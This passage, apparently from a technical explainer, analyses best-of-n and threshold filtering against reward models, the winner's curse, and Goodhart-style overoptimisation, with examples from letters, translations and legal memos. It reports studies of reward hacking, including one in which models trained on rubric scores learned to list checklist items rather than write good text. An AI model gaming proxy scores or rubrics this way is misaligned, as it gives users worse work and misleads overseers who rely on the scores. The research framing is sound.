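The returns diminish quickly because a letter that already beats 94% of drafts can gain at most six percentage points. Going from 16 drafts to 64 takes four times as much compute and adds about four points to the win rate. Each further quadrupling also adds nearly log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence, so the text keeps moving away from the generator's usual output while the win rate barely changes.

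An average score has no ceiling like the 100% limit on a win rate, but there is a limit to how fast it can grow as drafts are added. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in average score can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, provided extreme scores are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a similar limit for scores that stay within a fixed range. Doubling the largest possible gain therefore requires four times the divergence. Starting from four drafts, this takes about 34 drafts, and doubling the gain again takes more than 70,000.

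### Why the formulas can't tell a good filter from a bad one

Both formulas contain n but not the score. A developer might report that the reward model prefers the selected letter to an unselected one 94% of the time. That would be true of any scoring rule that gives every letter a different score, and a client could learn from it only that the filter compared 16 drafts. In WebGPT, where Nakano and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, the formula gives a win rate of 98% on the reward model's own score. Human judges preferred the selected answers 68% of the time, and only that figure is evidence about the reward model.

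A small KL divergence doesn't show that a filter selected the right thing. With 16 drafts, a filter that picks the most accurate letter moves the output by 1.84 nats, and so does one that picks the longest. The divergence would still be 1.84 nats if a program converted each letter into a meaningless but repeatable number and selected the highest, although the selected letters would be no better or worse on average.

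Keeping the divergence small is useful because a model that stays close to its starting point largely keeps the abilities it had. Beirami and colleagues suggest that guarantees about this closeness could help a compliance team make sure that a filtered model hasn't drifted too far from one it has already approved. For best-of-n with four drafts, the guarantee is that a mistake that occurs in 1% of unselected letters can occur in at most 4% of selected ones. But this means that a divergence of only 0.64 nats allows a fourfold increase in a serious mistake, which would matter a great deal to a law firm.

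In an experiment by Gui and colleagues, estimated KL divergence didn't reflect large differences in the length of answers. The researchers trained a small language model in several ways on chat requests and on summaries of Reddit posts, and measured win rates with a separate reward model. Two common methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers could match the win rate of the researchers' own method only by nearly doubling the average length of the answers. Part of the problem is that a trained model's divergence has to be estimated from samples, which is hard for whole texts. Best-of-n avoids this estimation because its divergence follows from n.

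In the same experiment, best-of-8 barely changed the length of the answers. That result depends on the reward model, but the formula would have given 1.20 nats even if the filter had always picked the longest answer.

### When the same text comes up more than once

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. Researchers had treated it as the exact value for years, but its derivation assumes that the generator will practically never write the same text twice. When texts do repeat, additional drafts change the output less than the formula implies.

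The filter selects a given text when all n drafts score at or below it and at least one of them is that text. If G is the probability that a draft scores at or below the text and F is the probability that it scores strictly below, the exact probability of selecting the text is Gⁿ − Fⁿ. Suppose a generator can write only two letters, each half the time, and the reward model scores the sympathetic one higher. With eight drafts, the filter selects the other letter only when all eight are copies of it, which happens once in 256 times. The true divergence is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. However many drafts the tool writes, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the sympathetic letter's probability can at most double. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because half the comparison letters are identical to the selected one and count as ties.

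A more realistic generator writes one standard reply 10% of the time, and that reply also gets the highest score. That reply's probability can rise at most tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and every lower-scoring text has a smaller multiplier, so the average logarithm of the multipliers is at most log 10, or 2.30 nats. The table compares the usual formula with a tighter bound from Beirami and colleagues that accounts for the top text's probability.

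| Drafts (n) | Usual formula (nats) | Tighter bound when the top text has probability 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 |

With four drafts the difference is negligible, but with 64 the formula overstates the divergence by almost 0.9 nats. With 64 drafts, nearly every selected reply is the standard one, and most of the computation goes into finding it again.

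Long texts written from scratch rarely have this problem. If each token in a 300-token letter had an 80% chance of being chosen, that exact letter would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁹. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the generator's most likely text, so for eight drafts of such a letter the error is negligible. The formula becomes inaccurate for short answers. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B model on four hand-picked prompts, the formula was already substantially wrong at around 20 drafts for questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

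A model will hardly ever write the same advisory letter or legal opinion twice, but it can easily repeat an appointment confirmation or a standard contract clause. Length alone doesn't reliably predict repeats, since a two-page letter built from a template with one free sentence has only as many versions as that sentence has. A low temperature makes repeats more likely for every kind of document. The simplest check is to generate a batch and count the identical drafts.

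If the best text is rare, the divergence can level off and then rise again. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a generator has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence soon settles near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the filter nearly always selects the best of the four common texts. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare text starts to appear. A firm that tested 16 drafts and then 64 would see no improvement and might reasonably conclude that the generator could not produce anything better.

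Beirami and colleagues also propose a more accurate estimate of the divergence, which replaces the unknown probability of the top text with the probability the generator gave to the text the filter selected. Anyone who can read the generator's token probabilities can calculate it. The researchers haven't proved that the estimate is, on average, at least as large as the true divergence, but it was in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. Earlier studies that plotted quality against the usual formula may have overstated how far best-of-n moved the text from the generator's ordinary output, and so made the method look slightly worse than it is.

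Tied scores have much the same effect as repeated texts. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that a proxy with many ties at the top keeps the divergence small. Suppose a checklist gives full marks to 20% of the drafts and the tool breaks ties at random. With enough drafts, best-of-n becomes a threshold filter that picks at random from that 20%, and the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats.

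### Threshold filters

A threshold filter is easier to analyse. Suppose it accepts a share a of the generator's drafts for one prompt. The accepted drafts keep their relative frequencies, and their probabilities must again add up to one, so the filter multiplies each by 1/a. Every accepted draft has the same multiplier, which makes the average of its logarithm simply

KL = −log a

A lenient threshold changes the distribution of drafts very little. A filter that passes 95% of them has a divergence of only 0.05 nats, compared with 1.39 nats for one that passes a quarter.

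If a fraction a of drafts pass the filter, an accepted draft beats the fraction 1 − a of unselected drafts that would have failed, and half of those that would have passed. Its win rate against unselected drafts is therefore 1 − a/2, or 87.5% when a quarter pass.

When the tool has to produce one letter, it can keep writing drafts until one passes the filter, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If each draft passes with probability a, this takes 1/a drafts on average, so the user can choose a threshold that makes the average equal to the n drafts used by best-of-n.

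| Average number of drafts | Best-of-n: win rate | Best-of-n: KL | Repeat until one passes: win rate | Repeat until one passes: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.97 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 4.16 |

For the same average number of drafts, sampling until one passes a threshold gives a higher win rate than best-of-n but moves the text further from the model's original distribution, by almost one nat more when n is large. At the same divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate. For example, at 1.84 nats, best-of-16 wins 94% of the time and a threshold wins 92%. The choice depends on whether the user is more concerned about computing power or drift. When the proxy score is only roughly right, drift is usually the more serious concern, because selecting hard on that score can lower true quality.

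Sampling until a draft passes also makes the number of drafts unpredictable. If one draft in 16 passes, about 4% of requests will need more than 48 drafts, and if no draft can pass, the tool will run until someone stops it. A user waiting for a letter would probably prefer best-of-16, which always generates 16 drafts.

The acceptance rate also varies between prompts. Suppose a developer generates equal numbers of refusal letters and thank-you letters, and a single threshold accepts 5% of the refusals and 50% of the thank-you letters. Filtering then produces a divergence of 3.0 nats for the refusals and 0.69 for the thank-you letters, and leaves ten thank-you letters for every refusal. The divergence for the whole collection, which includes the changes in both wording and mix, is −log 0.275, or 1.29 nats. A developer who looked only at that figure would not see that almost all the refusals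 had been removed.

Developers who build training data often keep several drafts per prompt instead of one. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of keeping the K highest-scoring of M samples. Its experiments are mainly on images and molecules, but the formula depends only on ranks, so it applies equally to letters. Keeping the best two of eight drafts multiplies the probability of a top letter by up to 4, compared with 8 when only the best is kept. For a letter in the middle of the ranking, the factor is 0.25 instead of 0.06. Keeping two is therefore a gentler selection, and it yields twice as much training text from the same drafts.

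### The best possible trade of score against divergence

Best-of-n and threshold filters are two of many ways to favour high-scoring drafts. To judge them, it helps to know the highest average score that any method could reach for a given divergence. A user can set a price β for each nat and look for the output distribution with the largest value of

average score − β × KL

The exponentially tilted distribution multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the text's score, and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, the multiplier for a letter is about 2.7 times as large as the multiplier for one that scores half a point lower.

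To prove this, we can rewrite the quantity above, for any output distribution q, as β log Z − β × KL(q, tilted), where KL(q, tilted) is the divergence of q from the tilted distribution. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so the total is largest when q is the tilted distribution and the divergence is zero.

The acceptance rule that Liu and colleagues took from statistical rejection sampling also targets the tilted distribution. Anil and colleagues restate the standard result that drafts accepted by such a rule follow this distribution exactly, provided the rule compares each score with a maximum that no draft could exceed.

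Best-of-n can fall well short of the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduces a variant that picks a draft at random with odds favouring high scores, gives an example with three possible texts. Their probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The next table compares best-of-n with eight drafts to the tilted distribution that has the same divergence, about 1.02 nats.

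| | Worst text | Middle text | Best text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-8 | 10% | 56% | 34% | 0.37 |
| Tilted distribution | 30% | 15% | 56% | 0.49 |

The middle text is only slightly better than the worst one, but best-of-8 uses only ranks, so it greatly increases the middle text's probability. The tilted distribution accounts for the size of the gaps and puts most of the added probability on the one much better text. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimum only at about 50 drafts.

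If the aim is instead to win as often as possible, regardless of the margin, a more elaborate selection rule would barely improve on best-of-n at the same divergence. Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest win rate on the score for each level of divergence. It is also a tilted distribution, but it uses the rank F in place of the raw score and multiplies each probability by an amount proportional to exp(cF), where c sets the strength of the tilt. Its advantage over best-of-n is largest at two drafts, where it wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-n wins 66.7%.

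The similarity arises because best-of-n's multiplier, nF^(n−1), can also be written as n × exp((n − 1) log F), which makes best-of-n itself a tilt with log F as the score. Best-of-n is much more effective at removing poor letters than at separating the best few, because log F changes steeply at the bottom of the ranking and very little at the top. With eight drafts, moving from F = 0.1 to F = 0.2 multiplies a letter's weight by 128, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by only 7%.

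Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-n exactly matches the tilted distribution on raw scores only when there is a maximum score and the distances below it follow an exponential distribution. In that case, most drafts score close to the maximum and a few score far below it. Nothing in reward model training produces scores of this shape, so an exact match would be a coincidence.

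A new proof also shows that the best-of-n and tilted distributions become close, measured per token, as texts grow longer. It extends an earlier result, which required each token to be independent of the ones before it, to texts where tokens depend on preceding ones. The score must still be a sum of contributions from neighbouring parts of the text, and the number of drafts must grow exponentially with length. For a 300-token letter and a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, n would have to be about 3.3 million. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions that best-of-n doesn't necessarily approximate the tilted distribution when the number of drafts is limited, as it is for anyone using 8 or 64.

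All these comparisons treat the score as correct. Sriraman and Block allow for a learned score that differs from true quality and reach a similar conclusion. Among methods that only draw drafts and score them, best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate, up to a constant or logarithmic factor, but not for average quality.

Which standard matters more depends on the document. Gui and colleagues favour win rate because people's comparisons show only which text is better, so the size of a score gap may mean little. They accept that win rate is the wrong measure when quality has an absolute scale. Professional text often has one, at least in part. Win rate treats a letter that loses for omitting the appeal deadline the same as one that loses for a stiff opening sentence, though only the omission could make the client miss her chance to appeal.

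## Why selecting harder can produce worse text

A reward model's score for a letter depends on both the letter's quality and the model's error, so selecting the highest score favours overrated letters as well as good ones. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. With the winner's curse alone, selected text is worse than its score suggests but still better than unselected text. For quality to fall as the filter compares more drafts, the reward model must be wrong in a particular way about the drafts it scores highest.

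### The winner's curse

Suppose the quality of the accountant's letters follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. The score equals quality plus a normally distributed error that has the same standard deviation and is independent of quality. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning letter scores on average 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50 points, above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that on average. The winning letter is therefore 1.25 points better than an average letter, and the reward model overrates it by 1.25 points.

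| Drafts (n) | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Gain if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A letter's true lead over the average is always half the lead its score indicates, so true quality still rises with the score. Halving every lead doesn't change the letters' order, so the top-scoring letter is still the best choice, though the accountant should expect it to be less good than its score suggests.

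If quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the gain in score that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Gao and colleagues prove this formula. The share shrinks when the drafts are close in quality. If a strong generator's letters had a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the error stayed the same, a fifth of the gain would be real. The best-scoring of 16 letters would score 1.97 points above average but be only 0.39 points better. A filter is therefore least informative when every draft is competent, as is usual with a good drafting tool.

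### What a decline requires

Extra drafts do harm only if letters with higher scores are worse on average, at least near the top of the ranking. This never happens in the example above, where quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score at every level.

Selecting harder can produce worse text when the reward model has learned a pattern that stops holding at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In the accountant's letters, one sentence of sympathy might be an improvement and five might be irritating. If the training pairs only included letters with one such sentence or none, the reward model may score a letter with five highest. Such a letter may not appear among eight drafts but probably will among 800.

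Quality can also fall when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution is very large, usually one extreme draw accounts for most of it. A score is the sum of quality and error, so if only the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error.

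*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how raising a filter's threshold affects text quality when the reward model's error is independent of quality. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) If the error's tail is heavy enough and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of accepted text approaches that of unselected text as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises indefinitely.

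A simplified case shows how the first result arises. Suppose the score equals a letter's quality exactly, except that one letter in 1,000, good or bad, triggers a fault that adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points. Any letter with the fault then outscores every letter without it.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that a faulty score wins | Average gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
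| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

Quality peaks at around 130 drafts and then falls towards the level of an unselected letter. It doesn't fall any lower, because the fault affects good and bad letters equally. Selected text can be worse than unselected text only if the errors favour bad drafts, which is quite possible in professional writing. A letter that overstates the client's chances on appeal is a bad letter because of the overstatement, but it may score highly because the overstatement sounds confident and reassuring.

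Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores of the written texts were close to normally distributed, which suggests that the errors also have light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate, and found none with a very high score. But they think the errors probably depend on quality, in which case their guarantee that quality keeps rising doesn't apply.

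Their results also show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a higher score means better text. Suppose a developer trains a generator to produce texts scoring above some very high value t with probability c/t. This raises the average score by about c, however large t is. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how many times more common those texts have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm can grow more slowly than t, so by raising t the developer can bring the divergence as close to zero as they like while still increasing the average score by any chosen amount, without improving quality at all.

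### The experiment with a gold reward model

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many judgements, because the differences are small and researchers must measure them at many values of n. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model in place of people. This model, called the gold reward model, had six billion parameters, and they treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with each proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

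The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β measures how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still fitted. That makes it much more convincing than a curve drawn through finished data.

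The following table shows the formula's shape with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. A filter that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gets three quarters of the largest possible gain, whatever the constants. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is can therefore stop early, lose little of the gain, and save most of the computation.

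The winner's curse can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors it only reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They attribute part of the gap between the proxy's rising line and α to the winner's curse. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A firm that asked its accountants to compare a few hundred letters might therefore get a reward model too inaccurate to select with, although modern reward models start from much better language models and may need fewer comparisons.

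When the generator had six billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, selection improved the answers less because the unselected answers were already better. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

The researchers also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gain followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), and both the improvement and the later decline required much more divergence than with best-of-n. Best-of-n only searches among texts the generator already writes, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the model from the previous step, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning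 reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained generators directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries and used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the output. Win rates again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many runs with a loose limit on divergence did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

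The main weakness of the gold-model design is that a model defines true quality. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies from the GPT-3 family, so the models may share blind spots. If they all overrate confident letters, those letters will count as good in the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The peak could come earlier if qualified readers judged quality instead.

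### How much selection the training data can support

Training a reward model on more comparisons should allow harder selection before the text gets worse. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no simple rule for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, for a reward model trained on M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

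The rule comes from a model in which the quality of possible texts is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), however good the score is. The gain is also limited by the number of comparisons in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts and carry no information about any others, so the filter can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. If only a share p of all texts suits a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

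Aouad and colleagues also show that a filter can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among m texts takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) texts. Choosing the best suitable text from that ranking gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when K and M are large. Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2.

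K should therefore grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow faster than the square root of M but no faster than M. Suppose a firm has 1,000 comparisons and has found that eight drafts work best. With 4,000 comparisons, it should try between 16 and 32 drafts. With 100,000, the range is 80 to 800. Because p is unknown, the firm still has to find the starting value of n by testing.

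Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. If every text suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 37%. For professional text, where each comparison takes an expert's time, a firm might do better to spend the money improving the prompt or the generator.

To test the rule, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chat site and had a small language model write 600 answers to each. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they varied n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score its selected answers reached.

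With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but the exact form is less certain. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the result for √log M. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

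The fits test the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs, so the advice about n rests mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so their results can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. A firm's own data would probably have many prompts and only a few comparisons for each. About a third of the training prompts were about programming, and only 7% asked for creative writing. As in the earlier experiment, a model's scores stood in for true quality.

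### When a decline is certain

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which adding drafts must eventually make the selected text worse. They rank drafts by proxy score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and consider the average true quality at each rank. Best-of-n weights drafts at rank u by nu^(n−1), which concentrates on the very top as n grows. If true quality falls there as the proxy score rises, the average quality of the selected draft must eventually fall as n rises.

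The researchers derive four patterns from the slope of quality at the two ends of the ranking. If quality rises with score at both ends, more drafts always help, and if it falls at both ends, they always hurt. If quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top, adding drafts improves the selected text at first and then makes it worse. In the opposite case, the text gets worse first and then recovers.

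Their theorem states that quality has at most one turning point as n increases, but this is too general. Suppose average quality at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The quality of the selected draft then peaks at four drafts, falls until about 26, and rises above its earlier peak by 100. The theorem holds if quality changes direction only once along the ranking. Without that condition, a developer who sees quality fall between 4 and 16 drafts can't be sure that it would keep falling.

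Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained reward models. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 general instructions, very small proxies, and a gold model trained on human preferences. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. In others, the proxy disagreed with the gold model so much that it was best not to select at all. They trained these proxies on at least 10,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Even a proxy trained on that much data can therefore make results worse whenever it has two or more drafts to choose from.

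### Exam answers and translations

The decline also appears when quality is measured against known answers instead of by a gold model. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) applied best-of-n to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, using between 2 and 48 drafts. Accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They explain that reasoning can be coherent and still wrong, and that a large batch is more likely to include an answer whose reasoning looks much better than it is.

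Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in this test, leads the published RewardBench 2 results, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out a decline within 48 drafts. But selection was still clearly worthwhile in the main experiment, where the answer selected from 64 was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for an unselected answer. A smaller batch might have done better. Lin and Zhang were also promoting a rival method that improved steadily with more computation, so the comparison suited their argument.

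Translation is the closest test on professional text. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage, across 14 language pairs, and used an automatic quality metric to select one. Some metrics score each translation directly against the source text, which is ordinary best-of-n selection. Others need a reference translation, so the researchers scored each candidate using all the others as references and chose the one with the best average score. The baseline was a single translation generated at zero temperature.

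The table gives average results for selecting with three of the metrics. MetricX and MetricX-QE are closely related, as are CometKiwi and XCOMET, while chrF measures character overlap with a reference translation.

| Metric used to select | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | MetricX (lower is better) | CometKiwi23-XXL | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.58 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
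| MetricX-QE | 0.35 | 0.90 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.94 | 1.43 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.13 | 1.54 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Selecting translations with MetricX-QE cut their MetricX-QE error score by 70% and their error score on a closely related metric by 43%, but made little difference to their CometKiwi score and lowered their chrF score. Each metric's score improved most when that metric was used to select the translations. A developer who selected with one metric and checked the results with a related one would see a large improvement that might not be real.

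Kovacs and colleagues then asked human raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The same rater judged every version of a passage. Translations selected with a single metric were no better overall than the unselected baseline. The researchers suggest that the metrics may favour fluent but inaccurate translations, and inaccuracy is a serious fault in a contract or a patient leaflet.

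Selection may still have improved on a typical candidate and only caught up with the baseline, since a translation written at zero temperature is often better than a random draft. For a translation agency, though, the zero-temperature version is the obvious alternative, and it takes a small fraction of the computation. Selecting with a combination of metrics did beat the baseline in the same evaluation. Some earlier studies also found that raters preferred selected translations, so the result may depend on the generator, the languages and the metric.

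### Whether it happens with few drafts

Most drafting tools would compare perhaps 4 to 64 drafts, far fewer than the thousands in the gold-model experiments. Whether quality declines in that range depends on how much of the top of the ranking the reward model gets wrong. A best-of-16 filter picks a draft from the top 5% of the reward model's ranking 56% of the time, but from the top 1% only 15% of the time.

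Suppose a score ranks letters perfectly up to a point. Above that point, quality falls steadily as the score rises, until the top-scoring letter is as bad as the worst one. If 0 is the worst quality and 1 is the quality of the top-scoring letter under a perfect ranking, the selected letters have the following average quality.

| Drafts (n) | Top 5% of the ranking wrong | Top 1% of the ranking wrong |
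|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

With the top 5% wrong, quality is already falling at 16 drafts, and the best of 64 is much worse than an unselected letter. With the top 1% wrong, selecting from 16 drafts works well, and selecting from 64 is still more than four-fifths as good. Real errors are probably milder, but a flaw that affects one letter in 20 is common enough to matter in an ordinary drafting tool. A standard accuracy test on pairs could easily miss it, because few of the pairs would include a letter from the top of the ranking.

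The published results suggest that text selected from up to 64 drafts is usually still better than a random draft. People usually preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to unselected ones, and in the MMLU-Pro test, selecting from 64 drafts still gave a gain of eight percentage points. But quality can peak before 48 drafts, and in the translation study, selecting from 128 drafts was no better than producing a single careful one. No one seems to have plotted a comparable curve for letters, reports and legal opinions using the judgement of qualified readers. Until someone does, a small batch is the safer choice, since most of the gain comes from the first few drafts.

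## Expert checklists as the score in medicine, law and other fields

A law firm choosing between drafts of a memo can list what a good memo must contain and have a language model check each draft against the list. The list is called a rubric, and the result of the check replaces the reward model's score. The rubric gives the filter expertise that few general reward models have. But a draft can also score highly by mentioning everything on the list, and two studies from 2026 found that models trained on rubric scores learned to write that way.

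### From criteria to a score

An expert or a language model writes criteria for a specific prompt and gives each a weight, positive for something the draft should contain and negative for a fault. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights, with negative scores raised to zero.

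Suppose the accountant's client asks a tax lawyer whether to appeal her penalty. The lawyer's drafting tool writes two memos, and a judge model scores them against a made-up rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline for an appeal | +10 | met | not met |
| Concludes that an appeal would probably fail | +8 | met | met |
| Mentions that a reasonable excuse can cancel a penalty | +5 | met | met |
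| Mentions asking for a reduced penalty | +4 | not met | met |
| Mentions interest on the unpaid tax | +4 | not met | met |
| Mentions keeping proof of future filings | +3 | not met | met |
| Promises that the appeal will succeed | −8 | not met | not met |
| Score | | 23/34 = 68% | 24/34 = 71% |

Memo A has a page on whether the client's illness counts as a reasonable excuse, while Memo B notes in one sentence that such excuses exist. Both earn five points, because the criterion only requires a mention. Memo B omits the deadline, but three one-line remarks earn enough points to make up for it, and the filter selects Memo B.

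For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts reserve weights of 8 to 10 for points that an adequate answer has to include. Even with weights this large, a few minor points can outweigh an essential one in a weighted sum.

Some researchers, including Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also give credit for each fault a draft avoids, and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. This doesn't change the ranking of drafts for one prompt, so best-of-n would nearly always choose the same memo. A threshold filter could give different results, since a blank page would score 19% on the lawyer's rubric instead of zero.

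### Why use a rubric

If a criterion states the correct deadline, a judge model can check whether a memo gives it without any expertise in tax law. PRBench's experts had to include in each criterion everything the judge would need. A lawyer can also see which criteria a memo failed, which a reward model's single score doesn't show.

Specific criteria can bring a judge much closer to expert opinion. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two judges of answers from AI health assistants against six clinical experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.43 for a judge that followed general principles and 0.79 for one that checked yes-or-no criteria.

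A general rubric may not help. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had two models compare radiology reports with reference reports. Compared with a simpler prompt that asked for error counts and an overall score, giving the models a rubric lowered their correlation with radiologists in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. The models also tended to miscount errors such as omissions, which in legal text would include a missing appeal deadline.

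Good criteria take a lot of expert work to write because they are specific. For PRBench, 182 professionals wrote the rubrics for 1,100 tasks. A firm could reasonably write one rubric for each kind of letter it often sends, but a model would have to write the rubrics for unusual requests.

### Professional benchmarks and their judges

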